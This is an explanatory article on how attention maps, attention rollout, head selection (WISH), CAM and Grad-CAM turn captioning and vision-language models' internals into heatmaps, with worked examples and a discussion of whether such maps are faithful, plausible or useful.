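# Attention maps and activation visualisation as explanations of image captioning and other deep networks

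## What is a visual explanation, and what would make it reliable?

Neural networks caption photographs, sort them into categories and answer questions about them. In doing so, they compute millions of intermediate numbers between the image and the output. People can't read these numbers directly, so researchers turn some of them into pictures, called visual explanations. The most common kind is the heatmap, or saliency map, a coloured overlay that scores each region of an image by its importance to one output. *AnswerMap* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, gives the example of a radiologist who has a machine-generated report and needs to know which part of the scan an answer came from. A heatmap seems to show this at a glance.

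Suppose a captioning model receives a photograph of a dog leaping in a park and outputs "a dog catches a frisbee", and a heatmap for the word "frisbee" highlights the disc. The heatmap shows that some procedure gave the area around the disc a high score. On its own, it doesn't establish that the disc's pixels produced the word, that the model would have output something else without the disc, or that the caption is right, though a viewer may conclude any of these. How useful the score is depends on how the procedure works and whether anyone has checked it against the model's behaviour. This example is invented, but *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) includes similar maps for each word of a caption about a woman throwing a frisbee in a park.

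### How a captioning model gets from pixels to words

Xu and colleagues' captioner has two main parts, an encoder for the image and a decoder for the sentence. The encoder is a convolutional network. Each layer contains many channels, and each channel applies one small filter at every position of its input. The filter's output at each position is an activation, and the grid of activations from one channel is a feature map. A "unit" is a single neuron or a single channel.

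In this captioner, the encoder produces 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, which together form a grid of 196 positions with a vector of 512 numbers at each. The input image is 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. This correspondence is loose because the activations in a cell depend on a larger patch of the image, and the patches of neighbouring cells overlap heavily. A bright area over the disc therefore marks a grid position whose vector also contains information about the disc's surroundings.

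The decoder outputs one word at a time. It is a recurrent network, which means that it carries a running state from each word to the next. At every step it combines that state with the previous word and with a summary of the image, then computes a score for each word in its vocabulary (10,000 words in this case). A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

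Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only "frisbee", "ball" and "stick", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the score of "ball" then dropped to −1, the probability of "frisbee" would rise to about 0.84, even though its own score had not changed. A visual explanation of a word's probability can therefore differ from a visual explanation of its score.

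Attention produces the summary of the image. At each step the decoder assigns each of the 196 positions an attention weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the 196 vectors. (Softmax produces these weights too; the next section gives the formulas.) If the cell over the disc has a weight of 0.6, its vector makes up 60 per cent of the average. An attention map is a heatmap of these weights.

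Such a map covers only the image, but the words already in the caption also influence the next one. In *Explain and Improve*, Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) measured this influence by scoring the earlier words of a caption for their relevance to a later word, then removing the three most relevant while leaving the image unchanged. The probability of the later word fell more often, and by more, than when they removed three words at random. After "a dog catches a", a model trained on thousands of captions may well favour "frisbee" even without evidence from the image. A map over the pixels cannot show the text's influence, and Sun and colleagues point out that attention maps alone cannot separate it from the image's influence.

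Many heatmaps rely on the gradient instead of attention. The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes. For example, if brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score of "frisbee" by 0.02, the gradient there is 2. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains the idea with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. The approximation holds for small changes to the image, but it may not predict how the score would change if the whole frisbee were removed.

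Much of this machinery has changed since about 2020. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. The transformer drops the recurrent state and uses a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention computations, called heads, run in parallel and let every position draw directly on the others (only on earlier ones when generating text). The transformer still generates text piece by piece, conditioning each piece on those before it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the same design to images by cutting each image into square patches and treating each patch like a word. A vision-language model (VLM) typically joins an image encoder to a large language model, which generates a caption or an answer.

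Image transformers differ from convolutional encoders in two ways that matter for reading a map. Each convolutional layer mixes only neighbouring positions, whereas attention in an image transformer can mix the whole picture from the first layer on, so the vector at the disc's position may soon hold information about the grass, and the vector at a patch of sky may hold information about the disc. The transformer also no longer gives one attention map per word. The smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 sets of weights per image, and their largest has 32 layers of 16. Somebody has to choose among these sets or combine them, and the resulting map depends on that choice.

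### Heatmaps and feature visualisations

A heatmap explains one output for one image. Other visualisations explain a unit in the network, regardless of the input image. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds in the same paper. To make a saliency map, they took a photograph and a class, such as a breed of dog, and ranked the photograph's pixels by the gradient of the class score. To make a class image, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels step by step, keeping the network fixed, until the class score was high. The result was a synthetic picture with several aspects of the class's appearance jumbled together.

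The second procedure is feature visualisation. Its target can be a class score, as here, a neuron at one position, or an entire channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill*, distinguishes it from attribution in terms that many researchers have kept. Feature visualisation generates examples of what part of a network responds to, while attribution, which includes heatmaps, finds the part of an example responsible for the network's response.

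In the frisbee case, suppose a feature visualisation shows that a channel responds strongly to pale ellipses. This does not establish whether the channel affected the caption. The heatmap does concern this caption, but it gives only a location. It does not show whether the disc mattered because of its outline, its colour or its position near a dog's mouth. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, treats this as a possible intrinsic limit of attribution, which indicates "where" to look.

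The regions highlighted in a saliency map answer a particular question, but that question is seldom stated, and a viewer who assumes the wrong one will misread even an accurate map. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that researchers have never agreed on what saliency maps are for. In their example, a map of a husky photograph that highlights the texture of the fur may be a good answer to "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" but a poor one to "why a dog and not a cat?". Likewise, "why frisbee?" and "why frisbee and not ball?" can call for different maps of the same photograph, because the whole disc might matter for the first question and only its flat rim for the second.

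### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output. It is plausible if it looks right to a person. It is useful if it measurably improves a person's performance on a stated task, such as deciding whether to accept a caption. The distinction between faithful and plausible follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that many authors conflated the two. They considered this dangerous, and gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation.

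A map can look plausible without showing why the model produced a word. Suppose a model output "frisbee" because of the grass, the leaping dog and the words "catches a", and would have done so even if there were no disc in the picture. A heatmap that highlighted the disc would still look right. In *Who Brings the Frisbee*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) show a vision-language model called InstructBLIP describing a frisbee in a photograph of a boy on a green field, where there is none. They think the field probably prompted the error, since frisbees and fields often occur together in training data. That explanation is a conjecture about one picture, but the error proves that the model can produce the word without the object. In a photograph that does contain a disc, the same tendency would produce a correct caption, and nobody would notice the problem. The map could then mislead a viewer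 who has to decide whether to trust the model on the next photograph.

If the model stays the same and the map is faithful, the map highlights the grass and the dog but not the disc. To most viewers, this looks like a broken heatmap. If their task is to accept or reject this one caption, they may reject it even though it is correct. The same map would be valuable to an engineer looking for cases where the model relies on the wrong cues, so a map's usefulness depends on the task.

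A heatmap can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional text system whose heatmap marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users learn to distrust the maps that mark punctuation and make better decisions, even though none of the maps reflects how the model reached its output. An image version could be useful without being plausible either. Suppose a program paints a meaningless blob on the left of the photograph when the model gives "frisbee" a high probability, and on the right when the probability is low. If high probabilities tend to go with correct captions, people who learn the code will judge captions better, although the blob's position only signals the model's confidence and doesn't explain how it produced the caption.

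Evidence for one of these properties is therefore not evidence for the others. Xu and colleagues reported that their attention maps "correspond very strongly with human intuition", which is a finding about plausibility. Careful viewers cannot settle whether a map is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Usefulness has to be tested in experiments with people. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such experiments with 1,150 participants and found that the benefit of heatmaps varied widely among three realistic scenarios. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that standard faithfulness scores predicted that benefit poorly.

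### Necessity and sufficiency

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to measure because nobody can directly observe what drove the output. Researchers use proxies instead, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that reviews them, these rest on different assumptions and can disagree from one task or model to another. For heatmaps, the usual proxy is to alter the image and see whether the output changes. A region is necessary if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if it yields the output when shown alone.

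If the photograph contains one disc, that disc may be both necessary and sufficient for the word "frisbee". If there is a second disc on the grass, either might be enough for the word, so covering just one changes nothing and neither counts as necessary. *AnswerMap* points out that methods that cover one piece of an image at a time therefore miss any region that the rest of the image can substitute for. A disc can also be necessary without being sufficient. On a blank background, a pale ellipse could be a plate, and the model might need the dog and the park as well to output "frisbee".

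*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines stricter versions for image classifiers. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that preserves the classifier's label when a mask hides all the others. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels that changes the label when masked. "Minimal" means that no smaller set within it has the same effect, which rules out the trivial answer that the entire image is sufficient.

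Their examples show how little a sufficient region may guarantee. From a photograph of a ladybug, they extracted a small set of pixels that a standard classifier, ResNet50, still labelled "ladybug". Restoring a few more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt, and restoring the whole photograph changed it back. In a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels kept the label, but the classifier's confidence was 0.04, against 0.6 for the full image. Those pixels "yield the output" only if the output means the label alone, without the confidence. The result can also depend on whether the hidden area is filled with grey, a blur, part of another image or something else, so a claim that the disc is sufficient for "frisbee" is incomplete without specifying the filling.

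These conditions are so delicate that almost any heatmap method will fail on some image. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that an explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so it must lose something, and a search for counterexamples will nearly always succeed. They proposed that researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given neighbourhood of similar inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful outright. On that view, a heatmap method could be trustworthy for photographs of dogs in parks but not for chest X-rays.

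## How is an attention map made for each word of a caption?

The model computes attention weights in order to form each word, so a researcher only has to save them and draw them over the photograph. This directness is much of the appeal of attention maps, since a gradient heatmap needs a second computation after the model has produced its output. Turning the weights into a finished picture still takes several steps, however, and the picture leaves out parts of the computation.

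### Soft attention

The basic method is soft attention, which Xu and colleagues brought from machine translation to captioning. Before word number $t$, a small network $f$ takes each of the 196 grid vectors $a_i$ together with the decoder's running state $h_{t-1}$ and outputs a score for that cell. Softmax and the weighted average then give the image summary $z_t$:

$$e_{ti} = f(a_i, h_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_{k}\exp(e_{tk})}, \qquad z_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti}\, a_i$$

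The 196 vectors stay the same for the whole caption, so the map for "frisbee" differs from the map for "dog" only because the state has changed between the two words. The model learns $f$ along with its other parameters from photographs paired with captions, without labels showing which cell belongs to which word.

In a picture with only four cells, containing the disc, the dog, some grass and some sky, the scores might be 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48, so the weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the first number in each cell's vector is 1 for the disc, 0.2 for the dog and 0 for the other two, the first number of the summary is 0.64 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.2, or about 0.69. The real model does the same for all 512 numbers.

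The summary then enters the formula for the next word:

$$p(y_t) \propto \exp\big(L_o(E y_{t-1} + L_h h_t + L_z z_t)\big)$$

$E$ and the $L$s are learned matrices, and the three terms in the inner bracket stand for the previous word, the updated state and the image summary. The attention map shows the weights used to compute the image summary. But the state also carries image information, because it starts from the unweighted average of all 196 vectors and takes in a new summary at every step. A cell that is dark in the map for "frisbee" may still have contributed to that word through the initial average or an earlier summary.

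To draw the map, Xu and colleagues enlarge the grid of weights by a factor of 16, to the size of the input image, and smooth it with a Gaussian filter. The filter creates the soft glow around an object in these pictures.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −8, −9, −10 and −11 give the same weights as 2, 1, 0 and −1. Even if nothing in the photograph is relevant to the next word, the weights add up to 1 and the map has a brightest spot.

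Training can also move the bright areas for reasons unrelated to the current word. Xu and colleagues added a penalty that encourages the model to spread its attention equally over the image across a whole caption. A ten-word caption has ten units of weight to divide among 196 cells, so the penalty is smallest when each cell receives a total of about 0.05. They report that the penalty improved the captions. However, a cell may now receive some weight partly because it received little for earlier words.

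Xu and colleagues also tried hard attention, which treats the weights as probabilities. The model draws one cell at random and passes on only that cell's vector, so in the example the disc would supply the whole summary 64% of the time and the sky 3%. Ordinary gradient training does not work through a random draw, so they trained this version with a method from reinforcement learning. The two versions scored about equally well on standard caption metrics. The models in the rest of this section all use weighted averages.

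### When the text supplies the next word

A captioner can predict some words with little information from the image. For example, "phone" is nearly certain after "talking on a cell". In *Knowing When to Look*, Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) found that their captioner with ordinary soft attention spread its weights around the edges and corners of the photograph when it produced "of". They proposed adaptive attention, which lets the model put weight on something other than the image.

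The alternative is a vector called the visual sentinel, $s_t$, a filtered copy of the decoder's memory. The model scores the sentinel much as it scores the image cells (49 of them here, in a 7 by 7 grid) and puts all 50 scores through one softmax. The sentinel's weight is $\beta_t$, and the model predicts the word from the decoder's state and a mixture:

$$\hat{c}_t = (1-\beta_t)\, c_t + \beta_t\, s_t$$

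where $c_t$ is the usual weighted average of the image cells. Return to the four cells with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. A sentinel score of 0.24 makes β equal to 0.1, and a sentinel score of 4.64 makes it 0.9.

| | Weight in the map | Share of the mixture, β = 0.1 | Share of the mixture, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Grass | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
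| Sky | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Sentinel | not shown | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The map is identical in both cases, although the disc's share of the mixture is nine times smaller in the second. Drawing the shares instead of the weights would show this difference only on a fixed colour scale. Plotting software often rescales each map so that its brightest point has full colour, which would make the two pictures identical again.

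Lu and colleagues dealt with this by printing 1 − β, which they called the "visual grounding probability", next to each map. It was above 0.9 for words such as "red", "woman" and "snowboard" and relatively low for "phone". For "a", it was usually high at the start of a caption, where Lu and colleagues suggest that the model needs the image to tell one object from several. It was much lower in "on a table", since things are rarely on more than one table.

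The number is informative, but "probability" is too strong a term for it. The decoder receives an average of the whole image at every step, so its memory, and therefore the sentinel, can also contain image information. A word with β = 0.9 may therefore still depend on the photograph. The values also vary with the training data. When Lu and colleagues trained the same design on two caption datasets and ranked the words common to both by this number, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.48.

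### Attention over detected objects

With a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image. Lu and colleagues used their maps to locate the objects named in the captions. This worked well for cats, beds and buses but poorly for small objects such as frisbees.

Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, replaced the grid with boxes. An object detector first proposes up to 100 boxes, and the encoder averages the activations inside each into one vector of 2,048 numbers. Keeping only the 36 best boxes worked almost as well. The model then computes the scores, softmax and weighted average as before, with boxes in place of cells. For display, Anderson and colleagues transfer the boxes' weights to the pixels and outline the box with the largest weight in red. In their example, "Two men playing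 frisbee in a dark field", the map for "playing" highlights the frisbee and one player's mouthguard, and the map for "dark" covers the night sky.

These maps look far more precise than a smoothed grid. The precision comes from the detector, which had learned to find 1,600 kinds of object before the captioner assigned any weights. Parts of the scene outside every box cannot receive weight. The vector for a box also averages everything in it, so a bright box around a dog with a disc in its mouth does not show whether the dog or the disc mattered.

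### Many heads, many layers

In all the models so far, each word has one set of weights. With multi-head attention it has many. A head computes a query vector from the position that is about to produce the next word, and a key vector for every position it can draw on. The score of a position is the product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d$:

$$\alpha^{(h)} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q^{(h)} K^{(h)\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

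Each head uses its weights to average its own set of "value" vectors, and a learned matrix then mixes the results of all heads. Sun and colleagues studied captioners in which a recurrent decoder uses several such heads over the image. In a vision-language model, every layer of the language model has heads, and LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, has 1,024 in total. Each head's weights cover the image patches, the prompt and the words written so far, and together add up to 1. Cutting out the image weights and rescaling them brings back the sentinel problem, because the picture doesn't show how much weight went to the text.

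The simplest way to get one map is to average the attention weights. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, combine the weights on the image positions over all heads and layers and project the result back onto the image. This is fast and needs no gradients. But the average may not match any of the heads. If one head puts 0.9 on the disc and 0.1 on the grass, and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 on each. Averaging also counts every head equally, regardless of how the mixing matrix uses its output.

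Nor does an average allow for the information that positions have already exchanged in earlier layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced for language models, tries to trace the weights back to the input. It has to allow for residual connections, through which each layer adds its result to the vector already at a position instead of replacing it. The usual formula, given for example in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), treats the old vector and the new contribution as equal halves:

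$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\, I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

$\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ is the table of weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, with one row for each position that receives information. $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection. (Some papers, such as *GMAR* (2025), multiply $A + I$ without the halves. That changes every entry of $R$ by the same factor and leaves a rescaled map as it was.)

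Suppose that in layer 1 of a two-layer model, the grass position puts 0.8 of its weight on the disc and 0.2 on itself, while the word position attends only to itself. In layer 2, the word position puts all its weight on the grass. A map of layer 2 alone would mark only the grass. Under rollout, the grass position after layer 1 consists of 0.4 disc and 0.6 grass, and the word position takes half of its content from the grass position. The word's row in $R$ is therefore 0.2 for the disc, 0.3 for the grass and 0.5 for itself, so the disc appears in the rollout map.

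Rollout relies on strong assumptions. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, notes that the method assumes the content of positions mixes linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. Real layers also transform the vectors, and nothing guarantees that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, as the formula treats them. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes the result as propagation under the rollout formula, not as what happens to the model's internal vectors. Rollout also does not use the model's output, so for the same photograph and preceding words, it gives the same map for "frisbee" as for "ball".

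Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for models that read a whole input at once, and it may work poorly on models that generate text. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method, reports that rollout on a generative model produced large false highlights at the last two image patches. It suggests this happens because each position in such models can draw only on earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed an alternative, attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from input to output. For 12 layers and 196 patches, attention flow needs about 460,000 times as many steps as rollout, ignoring constant factors.

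Gradient-weighted attention brings the output back in. Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf published the best-known version in 2021. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen word's score with respect to that weight. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1 then counts for 0.05, whereas a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 4 counts for 0.4. In the form that Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, use for comparison, the method sums these products over the heads of a layer, sets negative totals to zero and accumulates the layers much as rollout does:

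$$B^{(\ell)} = \Big[\sum_h A^{(\ell,h)} \odot \frac{\partial o}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}}\Big]_+, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = R^{(\ell-1)} + B^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

Here $o$ is the word's score and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The maps for "frisbee" and "ball" can now differ.

Researchers don't always choose among these methods by testing faithfulness. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) also multiplies weights by positive gradients, but sums over a chosen range of layers. The paper's stated reason for preferring sums to rollout's products is that sums "captured more interesting artifacts", which is a judgement about how the maps look.

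### Choosing heads by their effect: WISH

Wahba and colleagues built WISH (Word-Informed Selection of Heads) on the idea that most attention heads have little to do with any given word, so a word's map should use only the heads that matter for it. They measure how much a head matters by knockout, blocking it from drawing on certain image positions, rescaling its remaining weights to sum to 1, and checking how far the word's score falls. They compute this score right after the head's own layer by applying the model's final scoring step to the intermediate vector there.

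To avoid a separate knockout for every head and word, they estimate the fall from gradients. Let $A_j$ be the head's weight on position $j$, $G_j$ the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight, and $\bar{G}$ the average of the gradients over all positions, text included, weighted by attention. For a blocked set of positions $R$, the estimated fall is

$$\Delta(R) \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_j}$$

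Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its weight on the disc, 0.2 on the grass and 0.3 on the text, with gradients of 4, 1 and 1. The average gradient, weighted by attention, is 2.5. The estimated fall from blocking the disc is 0.5 × (4 − 2.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1.5. If all three gradients were 4, the estimate would be zero, because the disc's weight would move to the grass and the text, which have the same gradient. Gradient-weighted attention would give the disc a score of 0.5 × 4 = 2 in both cases.

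For each head, WISH applies the formula only to image positions where $A_j(G_j - \bar{G})$ is positive, so that evidence against the word doesn't cancel evidence for it. It then ranks the heads of all layers together by score. Typically a few heads score high and the rest form a long, flat tail, and WISH keeps only those before the bend where the tail begins. For the word "sheep" in a caption by LLaVA-1.5, it kept 71 of the 1,024 heads. Across six models and four datasets, the average number kept ranged from 57 to 100.

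WISH produces a gradient heatmap, using attention to decide which heads to draw on but leaving attention weights out of the map itself. For each selected head, it takes the positive gradients $G_j$ over the image, which is meant to avoid attention sinks, the positions that receive much attention whatever the question. It replaces each value with the median of the 3 by 3 block around it to remove isolated bright cells. It then combines the heads by a weighted median in which higher-ranked heads count for more, and stretches the result to run from 0 to 1, which again hides how strongly the word depended on the image.

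The estimate is accurate for what it estimates. When Wahba and colleagues carried out the actual knockouts, the two rankings of heads were almost identical, with a median correlation of at least 0.999 for every model. (The saving is smaller than one might expect. For a single word, the exact knockouts took only about 1.5 times as long, though the gap grew to more than tenfold in large batches.)

To test whether the selected heads matter for the model's final output, Wahba and colleagues blocked all of them at once from the entire image and measured the probability of the object word. On captions for the PASCAL VOC dataset, the log probability fell by 0.21 to 0.88 on average, depending on the model, which corresponds to multiplying the probability by between 0.81 and 0.41. On a second dataset, COCO, it fell by 0.53 to 1.75. Blocking equally large random sets of heads changed it by at most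 0.04. Heads picked by the criterion of DEX-AR, an earlier method that compares each head's image and text gradients, had about two thirds of the selected heads' effect. Heads chosen because they put the most weight inside the object's true outline had at most 37 per cent of it, so a head can attend to an object without contributing much to the prediction of its word.

This test favours WISH, which selects heads by estimating the effect of nearly the same intervention. It also evaluates the heads rather than the map a viewer sees. On tests that remove or restore the highlighted parts of the image, WISH's maps did better than those of DEX-AR and the activation-based method TAM in 40 of 48 comparisons. They also covered the named objects better than most rival methods' maps did. But on a smaller set of about 100 words per model, the brightest point lay inside the object for only 22 to 39 per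 cent of words on the four newer models, compared with 76 and 83 per cent on the two older ones.

Wahba and colleagues also ranked the heads by their exact effect on the final probability, which is what a user wants explained. The resulting maps scored 8 to 16 points lower, on a 100-point scale of overlap with the objects' outlines, than maps from the ranking they chose. The researchers conclude that the final probability does not necessarily show where a head gets its evidence. They may be right, but a close match with the object is evidence that a map is plausible and cannot settle which ranking is more faithful.

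### Maps for "a"

Wahba and colleagues also drew maps for small grammatical words. In a caption about a woman leading a horse, the map for the "a" before "horse" marked the horse before the model had written the noun. They call this look-ahead grounding and tested it on 2,984 nouns from captions by the six models. For each noun, they removed the image region ranked highest by the map for the grammatical word before it, such as "a", "on" or "three", and compared the effect with removing the regions for the caption's other grammatical words. Removing the region for the noun's own grammatical word lowered the noun's log-probability by 0.52 more on average. The difference was positive for all seven map methods they tried, so it isn't specific to WISH. Removing the region also made the grammatical word itself less likely.

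The effect on the maps is real but small. The WISH map for a grammatical word overlapped the coming object by only 2.7 percentage points more than it overlapped the other objects. This doesn't prove that the model has already selected "horse" when it produces "a". The model may instead use the region to determine whether there is one animal or several, which is how Lu and colleagues explain "a" at the start of a caption. Under either explanation, a bright area in the map for "a" can reflect real dependence on the image. A viewer who expects a blank map would dismiss that area as noise, and the evaluation published with TAM counts it as an error.

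## How are heatmaps made from activations and gradients?

Many networks don't compute the attention weights needed for an attention map. To explain these networks, researchers combine activations, which show where in the picture each channel responded, with gradients, which show how much a response matters to an output.

### Class activation mapping

The simplest case is a classifier whose last step is a weighted sum. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that add up each final feature map over all its positions, which gives one number per channel, and then compute the score of a class as a weighted sum of those numbers. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ the weight that the network has learned for channel $k$ and class $c$. Then

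$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

Both expressions for $S_c$ contain the same products, added in a different order. $M_c$ is the class activation map (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues enlarge to the size of the photograph. Its entries add up to the class score, so each entry is that position's share of the score. (They left out the constant that such a layer usually adds, because it hardly affected accuracy.)

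The difference between two classes' maps therefore sums to the difference between their scores. For a classifier of this kind, subtracting the "ball" map from the "frisbee" map explains why it chose "frisbee" over "ball", at least at the level of grid positions. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part of a building and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

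Few networks had this form. In the popular classifiers AlexNet and VGGnet, further layers between the feature maps and the output mixed all positions together. Zhou and colleagues removed these layers, added a new convolutional layer and retrained the networks on 1.3 million images. VGGnet's top prediction was then wrong for 33.4 per cent of images, up from 31.2 per cent. AlexNet's error rate rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, though adding two more layers reduced it to 44.9 per cent. The map therefore explains the rebuilt network, which may not use the same evidence as the original.

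The maps located objects surprisingly well. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright area and counted an image as an error if none of five guesses had both the right class and a good box. Their best network, trained only on class labels, had an error rate of 37.1 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent for AlexNet, which was trained on images with the boxes marked.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to get such a map without rebuilding the network. They replace the learned weight $w_k^c$ with an average gradient. If $y$ is the score to be explained and $A^k$ is the feature map of channel $k$, with $Z$ positions, then

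$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last step is to enlarge $L$ to the size of the image.

In Zhou and colleagues' networks, the gradient of the class score with respect to channel $k$'s activations is $w_k^c$ at every position. Its average is therefore also $w_k^c$, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from the ReLU. In other networks the gradient varies from position to position, so the average only summarises it.

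Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels and a grid of four positions:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \alpha_1 = 0.5, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \alpha_2 = -0.25$$

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

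The heatmap has one bright cell at the top left and three dark cells, each dark for a different reason. At the bottom left, neither channel responded. At the top right, the second channel responded and lowered the score. At the bottom right, the first channel contributed +1 and the second −1, so they cancelled out. Covering the bottom right cell might change the output a great deal if it disturbed one channel more than the other, but a viewer couldn't tell this from the heatmap.

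Selvaraju and colleagues chose the ReLU because negative positions probably belong to other objects. When they left it out, the error in locating objects with a single guess rose from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent. The ReLU therefore helps to locate objects, but it discards information that would help explain a score. As a partial remedy, they reverse the sign of the gradients and compute a second map of the regions that count against the output. In the example, the second map is 1 at the top right and 0 elsewhere, so the bottom right is still dark in both maps.

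Averaging the gradient loses information too. The weight $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ could come from a gradient of 2 at the bottom right and 0 at the other three positions. A small change to the first channel's activation at the top left would then not affect the score, yet that cell is the brightest in the map because the activation there is large and the average gradient is positive. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient. The first channel would contribute 0 at the top left and 4 at the bottom right.

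HiResCAM is one of many successors to Grad-CAM, and more elaborate weights do not always help. *Grad-CAM++* (2018) combines gradients from different positions with unequal weights. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) compares these methods on 180 medical images and 180 everyday photographs by removing or restoring the highlighted pixels, a type of test covered in the next section. Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM on all eight measures.

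The choice of layer also affects the heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, where the channels respond to whole objects or their parts and the grid still preserves location. Maps from earlier layers located objects progressively worse. In VGG-16, the classifier in most of their experiments, that last layer has only 14 by 14 positions, so the smooth outlines in a published Grad-CAM picture come from enlarging the map.

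The heatmap also does not show how strongly the model favours the output. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the right animals. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust, but it also shows that a map can look convincing for a class the model all but rules out, since the model gave "boxer" a probability of about $10^{-20}$.

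### Captions from a model without attention

Any output with a gradient can replace $y$, including a caption. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on neuraltalk2, a public captioner with a VGG-16 encoder and a recurrent decoder. The decoder receives the image once, before the first word, and has no attention weights to draw. They computed the gradient of a finished caption's log probability with respect to the encoder's last feature maps, then made the heatmap as they would for a class.

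The log probability of a caption is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each conditioned on the words before it. The gradient and the weight of each channel are therefore also sums over words. This produces one map for the whole caption, which cannot show which part of the image went with which word. A map for a single word uses only the gradient of that word's log probability. This log probability also depends on the scores of competing words, so a region can be bright for "frisbee" merely because it lowers the score of "ball".

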